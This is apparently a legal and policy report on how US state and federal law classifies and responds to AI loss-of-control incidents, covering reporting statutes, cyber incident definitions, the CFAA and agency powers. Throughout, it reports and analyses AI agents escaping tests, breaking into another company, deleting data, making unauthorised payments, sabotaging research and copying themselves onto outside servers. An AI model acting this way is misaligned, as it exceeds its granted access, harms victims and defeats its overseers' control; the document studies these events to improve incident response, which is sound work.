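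The main argument for wider triggers is that reports limited to deaths and billion-dollar losses would mostly cover events already in the news. Arnold and Llerena add that a developer often cannot know whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk to the public has grown, until someone investigates. The current definition depends on these findings, but an early report is supposed to prompt the investigation. They would require reports of loss of control and stolen models even when no harm follows. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security.

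The word "unexpected" would also cause disputes, because the developer decides what counts as unexpected. A plainer trigger, such as an agent gaining access to a system outside its authorised environment, would be easier to apply in an emergency and would have covered the July incident.

To limit the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief initial notice, with details to follow after the incident ends, and periodic reports that combine less urgent events without identifying companies. They would keep narrow triggers for disclosures that take a lot of work. This division seems sensible, because the current reports require so little that the burden is a weak reason to restrict them to disasters.

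New York could move some way in this direction without a new statute. The RAISE Act authorises its office to make rules and to consider additional reporting, including information gathered after a critical safety incident. It is less certain that the office could use this power to widen the definition of such an incident. California would probably need another act of the Legislature to widen its trigger, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

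### What a state office can do with a report

When a developer reports an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, SB 53 requires it to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to attach logs, name the victims or state whether the model is still running. It may amend the report when it learns more, but does not have to.

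Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review the report, but in practice it can then only pass it on. The law gives it no power to demand further records, send inspectors or order the developer to stop a model, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The office is at least used to working at odd hours and calling other agencies, which is less obviously true of New York's financial regulator.

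The office may pass the report to the Governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or "the federal government", but the law does not require it to share anything, sets no deadline and names no federal agency. Before sharing a report, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. A duty officer in Sacramento with an alarming report would therefore have to decide whether to call CISA, the FBI or CAISI without guidance from the statute. Illinois has nearly the same rule. New York's office has more discretion to send reports to other government bodies and may weigh the severity of an incident and any continuing danger.

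California and Illinois expressly allow their offices to pass on incident reports but give no similar permission for the quarterly summaries about internal use, which they restrict to staff who need to know. New York allows its office to share both. Arnold and Llerena find the California and Illinois limits confusing, since internal models may be the most important source of information for national security. They expect the federal government to play the central role in serious cases because states often lack the expertise, resources and political legitimacy.

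Federal rules could eventually replace some of the state reports. California's office may designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as the state's, and developers could then follow that standard instead, even if it doesn't require them to report to California. New York has a similar option but would require developers to send its office a copy of the federal report at the same time.

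New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming three contact people, which would help an official who needs to reach someone quickly. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement. This prohibition enforces the filing requirement, so a developer with a current statement would not breach it by having a serious incident. The specified fine is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

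California has used compulsion against OpenAI through the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, not through the office that receives incident reports. Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena, Duball reported on October 2 in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state sued on November 16, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The suit's caption cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance. Bonta is seeking penalties and an injunction, which could eventually restrict how OpenAI tests its models, but the state filed its request four months after the break-in.

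## Whether loss of control counts as a cyber incident

No federal statute has a separate category for loss of control, so officials have to fit an incident into an existing one. The obvious candidate is "cyber incident", because CISA and the FBI respond to those. Federal law has more than one definition of the term, but each is based on harm to information or computer systems. An agent that breaks into another company's computer systems meets these definitions fairly easily, but one that does damage using access its operator gave it may not.

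### The two main definitions

The wider definition comes from a 2014 law on the security of federal agencies' computers, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. As the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) gives it, in section 3552(b)(2) of title 44, an incident is an occurrence that does either of two things:

- It "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of the system that holds it.
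- It amounts to a "violation or imminent threat of violation" of the law, of security policies or procedures, or of acceptable-use policies.

The same section defines confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information. Integrity means guarding against "improper information modification or destruction", and availability means people can get and use information when they need it. An agent that wipes a database therefore harms integrity and availability.

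The first limb refers to an "occurrence" and doesn't mention an attacker or an intention to do harm, so a break-in that no human directed can qualify. The word "imminently" means the damage need not have happened yet. The limb is limited by the phrase "without lawful authority", which the section does not define. The phrase presumably excludes a hired tester who attacks a system with the owner's consent, or an administrator who takes a server down for maintenance. It may also exclude an agent that misuses access it was meant to have.

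The second limb requires only a broken rule, not harm to data or a lack of authority. That makes it the most useful wording in federal law for dealing with agents, because an operator can write rules for them, such as a ban on deleting live data or contacting outsiders. An agent that does either breaks the policy even if its credentials are valid. An organisation can draft its policies to cover what its software does, which would answer the objection that only people can violate a policy. Read literally, "violation of law" would make tax evasion a cyber incident, so a court would probably confine the limb to rules about information and computers. A limit on how much an agent may spend might then fall outside it.

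The 2014 definition binds federal agencies, not private developers. It has wider influence because NIST uses the same wording to define a "cybersecurity incident" in SP 800-61, its guide to incident response. NIST plans to update that guide following its May workshop. A new edition could cover agents explicitly without waiting for Congress, though it would not change the statute.

CISA works under a narrower definition in the Homeland Security Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), section 650 of title 6, an incident must put information on a system, or the system itself, in actual or imminent jeopardy "without lawful authority". An agent that breaks its operator's rules without endangering data or a system has therefore not caused an incident in this sense. The Act counts industrial control systems as information systems, so an agent that tampers with a power plant's controls could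 cause one. The Act also excludes from "cybersecurity threat" any action that only breaches consumer terms of service. This exclusion is not part of the definition of an incident, but it suggests that Congress did not want CISA to enforce websites' terms of service.

The second limb could decide whether the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model filed with the State Department were an incident. The form was open to the public and the department reported no compromise, so it is hard to say that the applications jeopardized anything, although false records can in principle damage a system's integrity. The filings might still be an incident under the 2014 law if they broke a statute or the website's acceptable use rules, but they probably were not one under the Homeland Security Act.

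### CIRCIA and its unfinished rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) further narrows the Homeland Security Act's definition. Under section 681 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, a "cyber incident" must have done actual harm, not just posed an imminent danger. Companies have to report only a "covered cyber incident", which is a substantial one "experienced by a covered entity". Congress left CISA to define by regulation which incidents are substantial and which entities are covered. According to the U.S. Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents*, a covered entity must report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that such an incident has happened, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom.

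CISA's proposed rule of April 2024, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, would cover any organisation in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business (Poireault, *US*, 2026). It would also cover some others, including hospitals and certain defence contractors, regardless of size. CISA estimated that the rule might reach 316,000 entities by 2033 (Jenner & Block, *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*, 2024). AI development is not one of the 16 sectors, but information technology is, so the rule would probably cover the largest developers. Whether it would cover Hugging Face is less certain and would depend on the size limit for its line of business.

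The draft also interprets "substantial" broadly. According to Morrison Foerster's *CISA's Very Broad Proposed Rule for "Critical Infrastructure" Entities* (2024), a cyber incident would qualify if it disrupted business or led to a substantial loss of confidentiality. Wiping a company database would surely disrupt business, but it would first have to be a cyber incident, which again depends on whether the agent had lawful authority.

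None of this was in force by late 2026. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, and then a target of May 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, and everyone else may do so voluntarily. Many commenters on the draft wanted a narrower scope, so the final version may cover fewer companies.

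Even a finished CIRCIA rule would fit loss of control poorly, because it puts the duty to report on whoever experiences the incident. In July, Hugging Face would have had to report, if the rule covered it, but it could not have named the developer because it didn't know whose model was running. OpenAI would have had no duty under CIRCIA to report what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

But OpenAI was also a victim of the server compromise it discovered on July 5. If the rule had been in force and the compromise was substantial, OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours, by July 8. By OpenAI's account, that was the day the agents first reached an outside website. OpenAI could have argued that a compromise of one research service was not substantial, and it might well have been right. Still, CIRCIA could sometimes produce an earlier warning than the state laws, because a compromised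 server is easier to recognise than a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

If a covered entity fails to report, the U.S. Code's *Noncompliance with required reporting* allows CISA to first ask it for information, then issue a subpoena or refer the matter to the Attorney General for a civil suit. It also requires CISA to consider how complex it was to determine whether a covered incident had occurred, a point that a developer would raise after an ambiguous loss of control. The draft would also make covered entities keep logs and other evidence for two years, and would protect their reports from public-records requests and from most use in enforcement. Frank Balonis, a security executive quoted by Poireault, cautions that this protection does not extend to the underlying incident.

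The reporting forms are designed for incidents caused by an adversary. On November 9 CISA announced a revised form for voluntary and mandatory reports. According to Mascellino, organizations use it to report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. They describe what happened using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a framework for adversary behaviour. A company whose own agent had destroyed its database would probably have to report the agent as an insider threat.

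Agencies other than CISA also collect reports. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites a federal count of 22 agencies with their own cyber reporting requirements, only three of which accept another agency's form. Healey argues that governments will not harmonise these rules until they work out which decisions the reports are meant to inform. After a loss of control, one urgent decision is whether to warn everyone else who runs the same model. The report would have to identify the model, which a victim often can't do. The U.S. Code requires CIRCIA reports to describe, among other things, the affected systems and the unauthorised access. Those details help defend other networks but may do little to trace the agent to its developer.

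### An agent that uses the access it was given

It is unsettled whether an agent that misuses its granted access, as in Case B, acts "without lawful authority". Courts have dealt with a similar question under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or who "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. A person exceeds authorised access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter".

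The Supreme Court interpreted those words in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database. He had a valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his authorised access because his purpose was improper. The Court disagreed, six to three, and held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Someone who is allowed into a part of the computer does not violate this statute by entering it for a bad reason.

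By that reasoning, an agent with permission to edit a database does not exceed its access by deleting the contents, even if nobody wanted them deleted. If the agent finds a stray password and uses it to open a second database, it has gone through a closed gate. An instruction such as "do not touch the live database" is harder to classify, because no technical barrier enforces it. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a gate must be technical or can also be a contract or a policy.

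A lawyer would certainly cite Van Buren on the meaning of "lawful authority" in the incident definitions, but the case is not binding on that question. The argument for following it is that permission on a computer should mean much the same thing throughout federal law. Companies could also apply the test quickly by checking what access the agent had. Without some such limit, an ordinary bug might count as a cyber incident. A faulty backup script with administrator rights can delete files its owner wanted to keep, and CISA presumably does not want a report each time.

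The argument against applying the Court's reading here is that the Court was interpreting a criminal statute. It worried that the prosecutors' view would make it a crime to break workplace rules, for example by sending a personal email from an office computer. That worry is much weaker when calling something a cyber incident leads to help or a duty to report instead of a prison sentence. In ordinary language, too, authority is narrower than access, so a bank clerk who has a key to the vault still has no authority to empty it.

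The broader reading seems better for incident response. An operator who is losing data needs help regardless of which permissions the agent had, and reconstructing those permissions may take days. A definition could address the backup script problem by requiring substantial harm, as CIRCIA does, or by counting only agents that disregard an instruction, though neither solution is established law.

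Unwanted payments raise a separate difficulty. When an agent makes one from an account it is allowed to use, the bank's records correctly show the payment, and nobody has leaked information, corrupted it or made it unavailable. The payment may therefore not have jeopardised any information, even if the agent had no authority to make it. The second part of the 2014 definition might cover the payment as a breach of policy, but the Homeland Security Act's definition probably wouldn't.

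### A hacking law that needs a person with intent

The CFAA's main offences also require a person or company to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which the incident definitions do not. An AI agent is not a person whom prosecutors can charge, so they would have to show that the developer or someone who worked there had the necessary state of mind.

At the Senate hearing on September 30, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the Hugging Face break-in. He said the result would read like an indictment with a confession attached. The substitution shows how clearly the conduct matches the crime, but it also assumes intent, which the crime requires. A company can be criminally responsible for what its employees intend, but no one at OpenAI is known to have intended to attack Hugging Face.

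*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawyers are divided. Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute. Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that defendants knew, at the time, the facts that made their access unauthorised. OpenAI learned what its agents had done only after the intrusion ended. Bailey also doubted that amending the statute would help, since such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

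Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks developers are losing this defence. The first company whose agents broke out could say it hadn't known they were capable of it, but after several such events no developer can. This argument has some force, particularly as OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the open internet in May. However, knowing that agents might break into something is closer to recklessness than to intending a particular break-in. The CFAA does punish people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they first intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Kajunju's argument might persuade a court if managers watched an intrusion and let it continue, but it is weaker if the developer discovered the intrusion afterwards.

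Hugging Face suffered a cyber incident whether or not anyone at OpenAI committed a crime. People can easily confuse the two questions at first, because victims normally report intrusions as crimes, as Hugging Face did.

### The October 2026 guidance

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is meant to close the gap by defining a separate kind of event, the SI control incident. Its definition is based on an agent's "significant uninstructed actions", while the cyber definitions are based on what happened to data or systems. The controls that the agent compromises can be "explicit or implicit", so emptying the company's bank account could count even if the operator never wrote a rule against it. The incident can occur during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organization.

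The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but posed "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". An example would be an agent that finds a way out of its test environment but is stopped at the last barrier. Under the Homeland Security Act, a near-miss might be an incident if it put a system in imminent jeopardy, but CIRCIA would exclude it because it caused no actual harm.

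In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA compare their definition of a control incident with the 2014 definition of a cybersecurity incident and conclude that the two "are not coextensive". One event can be both, because a control incident is defined by its source (an AI system) and a cybersecurity incident by its target (information or a system). In July, the same agents caused a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. This is a sensible way to divide the event, and it would let an agency help the victim before anyone had settled what went wrong at the developer.

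The footnote gives four examples of control incidents that could fall outside the cyber domain. Agents might operate physical machinery without permission, contact outsiders, make financial transactions, or exploit a weakness that someone left by mistake. These examples are less clearly separate from cyber incidents than the agencies suggest. Exploiting a misconfigured system is a common way to break into one. Tampering with machinery may jeopardise an industrial control system, which the Homeland Security Act treats as an information system. Any of the four might also break an acceptable-use policy, which would make it an incident under the second part of the definition the footnote quotes. The unwanted payment is the best example of a control incident that is not a cyber incident, but only under the Homeland Security Act's definition.

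NSA (2026) gave a simpler account in its press release of October 20, describing control incidents as significant actions outside the user's intent that have "real-world impacts". Its examples were unsanctioned network activity, data theft and the compromise of systems. All three are familiar cyber events, so a duty officer who had read only the press release might not realise that a model quietly sabotaging its developer's research is also a control incident.

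The guidance contains ten voluntary practices in five stages:

- **Prepare:** put technical controls in place, and get staff and the organisation ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor agents for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work and are secure.
- **Respond:** collect, keep and analyse evidence, and limit or shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
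- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly.

The preparations include running drills, setting severity criteria in advance and opening a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel would have helped Hugging Face in July only if the company had guessed which developer to contact.

The ninth practice is to notify the government, but developers have no legal duty to follow it. "SI control incident" is a useful description for federal agencies, but it is not a statutory category like "covered cyber incident," and it does not trigger any CIRCIA deadline.

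The number of notices could also be a problem. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. How many of these would call for a notice depends on what counts as "significant", and the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. Until they settle those scores, each developer has to decide for itself which escapes to report to the government.

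### The definitions applied to the four cases

The table is based on the wording of each definition. It does not account for the fact that the 2014 law binds only federal agencies, and the CIRCIA row applies the proposed rule as if it were in force. The CFAA row concerns a crime by the developer or operator, since the agent itself cannot commit one.

| | Case A: agents break into another company | Case B: agent misuses granted access | Case C: sabotage or copying inside the developer | Case D: uncontrolled copies on rented servers |
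|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2014 federal systems law** | Yes. The agents had no authority over the victim's systems. | Probably, if the agent broke a policy. *For:* the second limb needs no lack of access. *Against:* a spending limit may not be a security or acceptable-use policy. | Yes, if the model broke a security policy, even with valid credentials. | Probably. *For:* the copies may breach the host's acceptable-use policy. *Against:* if no rule forbids them, a paying customer's software harms nothing. |
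| **Homeland Security Act** | Yes, for the same reason. | Disputed for deleted data, unlikely for payments. *For:* access for a task is not authority to destroy. *Against:* the operator opened the gate, as in Van Buren. | Yes, if the model bypassed a control. Otherwise disputed. *For:* poisoned data has lost its integrity. *Against:* the developer let the model edit that data. | Yes, if the copies hacked their way in. Disputed if they pay. *For:* the developer's secret weights are exposed. *Against:* the host's systems are working normally. |
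| **CIRCIA** | Yes, if the victim is covered and the harm is substantial. The victim reports, not the developer. | Disputed, as above. The operator must also be covered and the harm substantial. | Possible, if the developer is covered. *For:* corrupted training data can be a substantial loss. *Against:* sabotage caught in time did no actual harm. | Disputed. *For:* the developer has lost the confidentiality of its weights. *Against:* a paid host has experienced no incident. |
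| **CFAA** | Disputed. *For:* earlier escapes told the developer what its agents could do. *Against:* no person intended this access. | Probably not. The gate was up, and nobody intended the damage. | Probably not. The systems belong to the developer, which did not intend the sabotage. | Probably not if the copies pay for their servers. If they break in, the dispute is the same as in Case A. |
| **SI control incident** | Yes. | Yes, if the action is significant. Unauthorised payments are one of the agencies' own examples. | Yes. No outsider need be affected. | Yes, if the model escaped by itself. Disputed if a thief released it. *For:* the copies may since have gone beyond the thief's orders. *Against:* an adversary directed them at the start. |

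## What the cyber agencies can and cannot do

President Obama issued the federal government's standing plan for serious cyber incidents in 2016. It divides the response among the FBI, CISA and the intelligence community, but gives none of them new power over a private company. After an incident like the one in July, most of these agencies could only offer to help the developer. The FBI could compel the developer to hand over evidence, but probably not to switch off a model.

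### Who leads under the 2016 directive

The plan is the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually called PPD-41. It names lead agencies only for a "significant cyber incident", meaning one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. The agencies work along three lines at the same time:

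- Threat response belongs to the Justice Department, acting through the FBI and a joint investigative task force. They collect evidence, identify who is responsible, look for other victims and disrupt the attacker.
- Asset response belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, acting through an operations centre that is now part of CISA. It helps victims protect and repair their systems, and looks for others with the same weakness.
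- Intelligence support belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which pulls together what the agencies know about the threat.

A private victim still runs its own business and deals with its own customers and lawyers, and the government typically stays out of that.

A Cyber Unified Coordination Group coordinates the three lines. Senior White House committees can order one, and any two agencies that regularly take part in cyber policy can request one. The government must form one when a significant incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed such a group in December 2020, after Russian hackers broke into federal networks through software made by SolarWinds.

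No single agency leads the group. Each lead agency coordinates its own line of effort and keeps control of its own people, and disputes go up to the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee. PPD-41 doesn't change any agency's legal powers. So it's fair to say that the FBI and CISA would coordinate the response to a break-in, but that doesn't settle who could force a developer to act.

PPD-41 focuses on attackers, but its definition of a cyber incident also suits loss of control. The definition covers events that jeopardise computers or information, and it omits the phrase "without lawful authority", which causes many problems in the statutes. The directive's opening paragraph also lists malfunction and human error among the dangers to networks. If an AI agent used valid credentials to wipe a database, the event could therefore be a cyber incident under PPD-41, though its status under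 the Homeland Security Act would be disputed.

### Whether the plan is still current

A presidential directive normally stays in force until a later president changes or revokes it. No public order appears to have changed or revoked PPD-41, but parts of it are out of date. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) puts the Cyber Response Group under the president's Cybersecurity Coordinator "or an equivalent successor". The White House abolished the coordinator post in 2018. Congress created a National Cyber Director in 2021 and gave that official a role in coordinating responses to major cyberattacks. The National Cyber Director may be the natural successor, but the annex doesn't settle this.

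The annex also ordered the Department of Homeland Security to prepare a national cyber incident response plan. The department published one in December 2016, explaining how companies, states and federal agencies should work together. CISA released a draft update for public comment in December 2024, but no final version appears to have followed, so the 2016 plan is probably still in use. It was written when no AI system could carry out a break-in by itself.

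### What each agency can compel

CISA's strongest powers are emergency directives and binding operational directives, which apply to federal civilian agencies but not to the military, the intelligence agencies or private firms. In the SolarWinds case, it ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software at once. It could presumably order them to disconnect an AI agent that had started deleting files. That would protect the agencies and embarrass the developer, but the developer could still sell the agent to everyone else.

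Private companies get CISA's help only if they want it. The Homeland Security Act provides for technical assistance and incident response "upon request", so a developer can decline help, or accept it for its servers but refuse to discuss its model. Otherwise, CISA relies on advice. Its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published with companies and foreign partners, covers how AI developers can voluntarily share information about incidents. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and agencies from four allied countries urged organisations not to give AI agents broad access to critical systems.

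CISA has a subpoena power separate from the one that will enforce CIRCIA reporting once that rule is final. It can require an internet provider to identify the customer behind an internet-connected system with a security flaw, if it believes the system belongs to critical infrastructure but can't tell who owns it. Congress designed this power so that CISA could warn the owner. CISA can use it to get a name and contact details, but not a developer's logs.

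The FBI has much broader powers because it can ask a judge for a search warrant. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, but the owner of the premises need not be a suspect. Agents could therefore search the servers of a developer that had done nothing wrong. Federal prosecutors can also demand documents through a grand jury subpoena.

Since December 2016, federal rules have also allowed judges to approve remote searches of computers outside their districts when someone has used technology to hide a computer's location, or when investigators are looking into damage to computers in at least five districts. The FBI has used remote warrants against botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and other malware. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a program used by Chinese state-backed hackers, from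 more than 4,000 computers in the United States. Of the cyber agencies' tools, this kind of operation is the closest to switching off software against its operator's will.

But the power depends on there being a crime, and the main hacking offences require intent. While the attacker is unknown, a judge would easily find probable cause. Once the developer shows that its own model acted without instructions, the FBI would have to argue that a person was still criminally responsible, or that it needed the evidence to find out. It could probably get a warrant on that basis early in an investigation. A warrant to delete or seize a company's working model would be much harder to get.

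NSA protects the government's classified and military systems and gathers intelligence abroad. It has excellent technical staff and can assist other agencies, but it is not a police force and has no general authority to inspect an American company's computers. Its intelligence powers concern foreign governments, organisations and people, so they do not cover an American company's model that is acting without human direction. NSA has an obvious reason to look into an incident until investigators rule out a foreign attacker, but its role is less clear after that.

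| | What it can require from a private company | What depends on the company's consent |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Evidence, with a warrant, or through prosecutors with a grand jury subpoena | Interviews, early access to engineers, shutting down a model |
| CISA | A customer's identity, from an internet provider, and later CIRCIA reports | Help on site, logs, shutting down a model |
| NSA | Nothing specific to an AI incident | Technical advice and joint testing |
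| CAISSI | Nothing | Access to models for testing |

### CISA's cuts

CISA would do its part with a much smaller staff than it had two years ago. It had roughly 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and lost about 1,000 of them within the year. It was preparing to hire hundreds of people by June 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD*). Then in September, after budget cuts, it announced that it would scale back services for critical infrastructure (Alger, 2026, *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*). New staff will help eventually, but experienced incident responders are hard to replace quickly.

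CISA has also lost influence in Washington. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was absent from the government's newest AI security project. Three weeks later, CISA promised more proactive defence and closer partnerships in a strategic plan. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as still recovering from its workforce cuts. In a November 2 memo, acting director Nick Andersen listed "leading national cyber defense" among CISA's top priorities (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). PPD-41 supports CISA's claim to lead on asset response, but the White House can assign AI incidents to someone else.

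### What the 2025 plan and the 2026 order assign

The White House had begun to plan for AI incidents a year before the July break-in. America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for existing incident response to cover AI. It assigned NIST, including its AI centre, to work with industry on standards, response frameworks and equipment for response teams. CISA was to revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyber incident, so that security officers would consult the AI centre and their own agency's chief AI officer.

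The plan also proposed a centre for sharing information about AI security threats. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* notes that Homeland Security was to lead it, with NIST's AI centre and the National Cyber Director's office. These assignments are sensible, but they concern preparation. The plan doesn't name an agency to take charge during an incident, and as a policy document it couldn't have given that agency power over a developer.

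President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, five weeks before OpenAI's agents reached the internet. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals mostly with AI as a tool for finding and exploiting software flaws, and the word "incident" doesn't appear in it. The main jobs are:

- CISA was to issue directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, and to help infrastructure operators get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate.
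- The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, in voluntary collaboration with industry.
- NSA was to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified testing process.
- The Treasury, NSA and CISA were to design a voluntary framework, consulting NIST, under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

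Some of this would help after a break-in. The clearinghouse could distribute patches for flaws that agents had discovered, like the ones in July. If Hugging Face had qualified for access to advanced models, it might have avoided its trouble with commercial safety filters. But the framework schedules government access around a planned release, and OpenAI had no plans to release the research prototype. Covino and colleagues propose clarifying that the framework applies from the moment a company starts using a model internally. Even with voluntary participation, this would be useful because it would tell developers when the government expects to hear from them.

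The order also rules out reading its framework as a licensing or pre-approval requirement. Its enforcement section directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This covers misuse but does not resolve the question of intent when a model acts by itself.

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the Congressional Research Service wrote for members of Congress, interprets the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety towards AI security. It uses "safety" for work such as aligning models with human values, and "security" for protecting models from outside threats. A loss of control is partly a safety problem, and safety has received less attention. The paper also notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

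A related memorandum of June 5 directs the NSA's AI Security Center, along with the Pentagon and other departments, to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. Neither the order nor the Action Plan names an agency to lead the response if a model escapes its developer's control.

### How CAISI became CAISSI

NIST's AI centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Its current name follows from a presidential order of September 29, 2026, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). By the time the October 16 guidance came out, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence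 (CAISSI).

The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using "AI" in early December. The inconsistent terminology is mostly a nuisance, but it could make it harder for a developer to find the right office during an incident.

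The renaming gave the centre no new powers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main government contact for testing and research. Its staff make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate models for dangers such as hacking and chemical weapons, and help write standards. They also assess foreign models, including GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to study the break-in. The listed duties do not include responding to incidents or inspecting companies without their consent.

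CAISI's staff probably understand misaligned models better than anyone at the FBI or CISA, which makes them valuable advisers. But the centre lacked a permanent head when it might have been most useful. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months as director, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. The article appeared on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

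### Case A, hour by hour

Suppose a software company finds an intruder in its network and calls the FBI. The intruder is a group of AI agents that have escaped from a developer's test, but the company doesn't know that. One call should be enough, because PPD-41 requires the first agency that learns of an incident to notify the others rapidly.

By early afternoon, FBI agents are collecting logs, and CISA has offered to help fix the vulnerabilities. This part of the system should work well because the victim wants help, the methods of intrusion are familiar, and the victim can rebuild a server without knowing who the attacker is.

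The difficulties start on Monday evening, when the FBI tries to identify the attacker. Threat response is designed for an adversary with accounts, money and a motive. The bureau can trace the traffic to rented servers and stolen accounts and get warrants for them, but it is looking for a person. NSA and the intelligence agencies are checking whether a foreign government is involved. The evidence that would show an AI is responsible is in the developer's logs, and the developer may not have noticed anything.

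Someone could telephone the few leading developers and ask them to check for runaway tests. Johnson names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations over the summer. CAISSI's staff would know whom to call, but PPD-41 gives the centre no standing role. NIST's parent department, Commerce, has a seat on the Cyber Response Group, and a coordination group can invite any agency it needs. The FBI could therefore bring CAISSI in on Monday night if someone thought to do so.

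On Tuesday morning officials have to decide whether the incident is significant, which means level 3 or higher on the 0-to-5 severity scale that agencies use. A break-in at one mid-sized company might not reach that level unless thousands of customers depend on the company. The danger that the same agents will attack someone else is a good reason to rate the incident higher, but on Tuesday officials may still think they are dealing with an ordinary criminal who works very fast. If they wait, there may be no coordination group in place when they learn otherwise.

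The developer recognises its own model at three on Tuesday afternoon. That timing is optimistic, since in July the same discovery came a week after the intrusion had ended. The threat actor is now known to be the product of a company with lawyers, investors and government contracts. The developer is also a victim, because the agents have taken over some of its servers, so it could qualify for asset response under PPD-41.

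CISA would then be offering technical help to a company that the FBI may be investigating. The developer's engineers are the best people to explain how to stop the agents, but their lawyers may advise them to say as little as possible, since an honest account of what managers knew could support a criminal case or a lawsuit by the victim. A coordination group can also include private companies, so the victim and the developer might attend the same meetings while preparing to sue each other. Separate meetings would help, but they would slow the exchange of information, which is the group's purpose.

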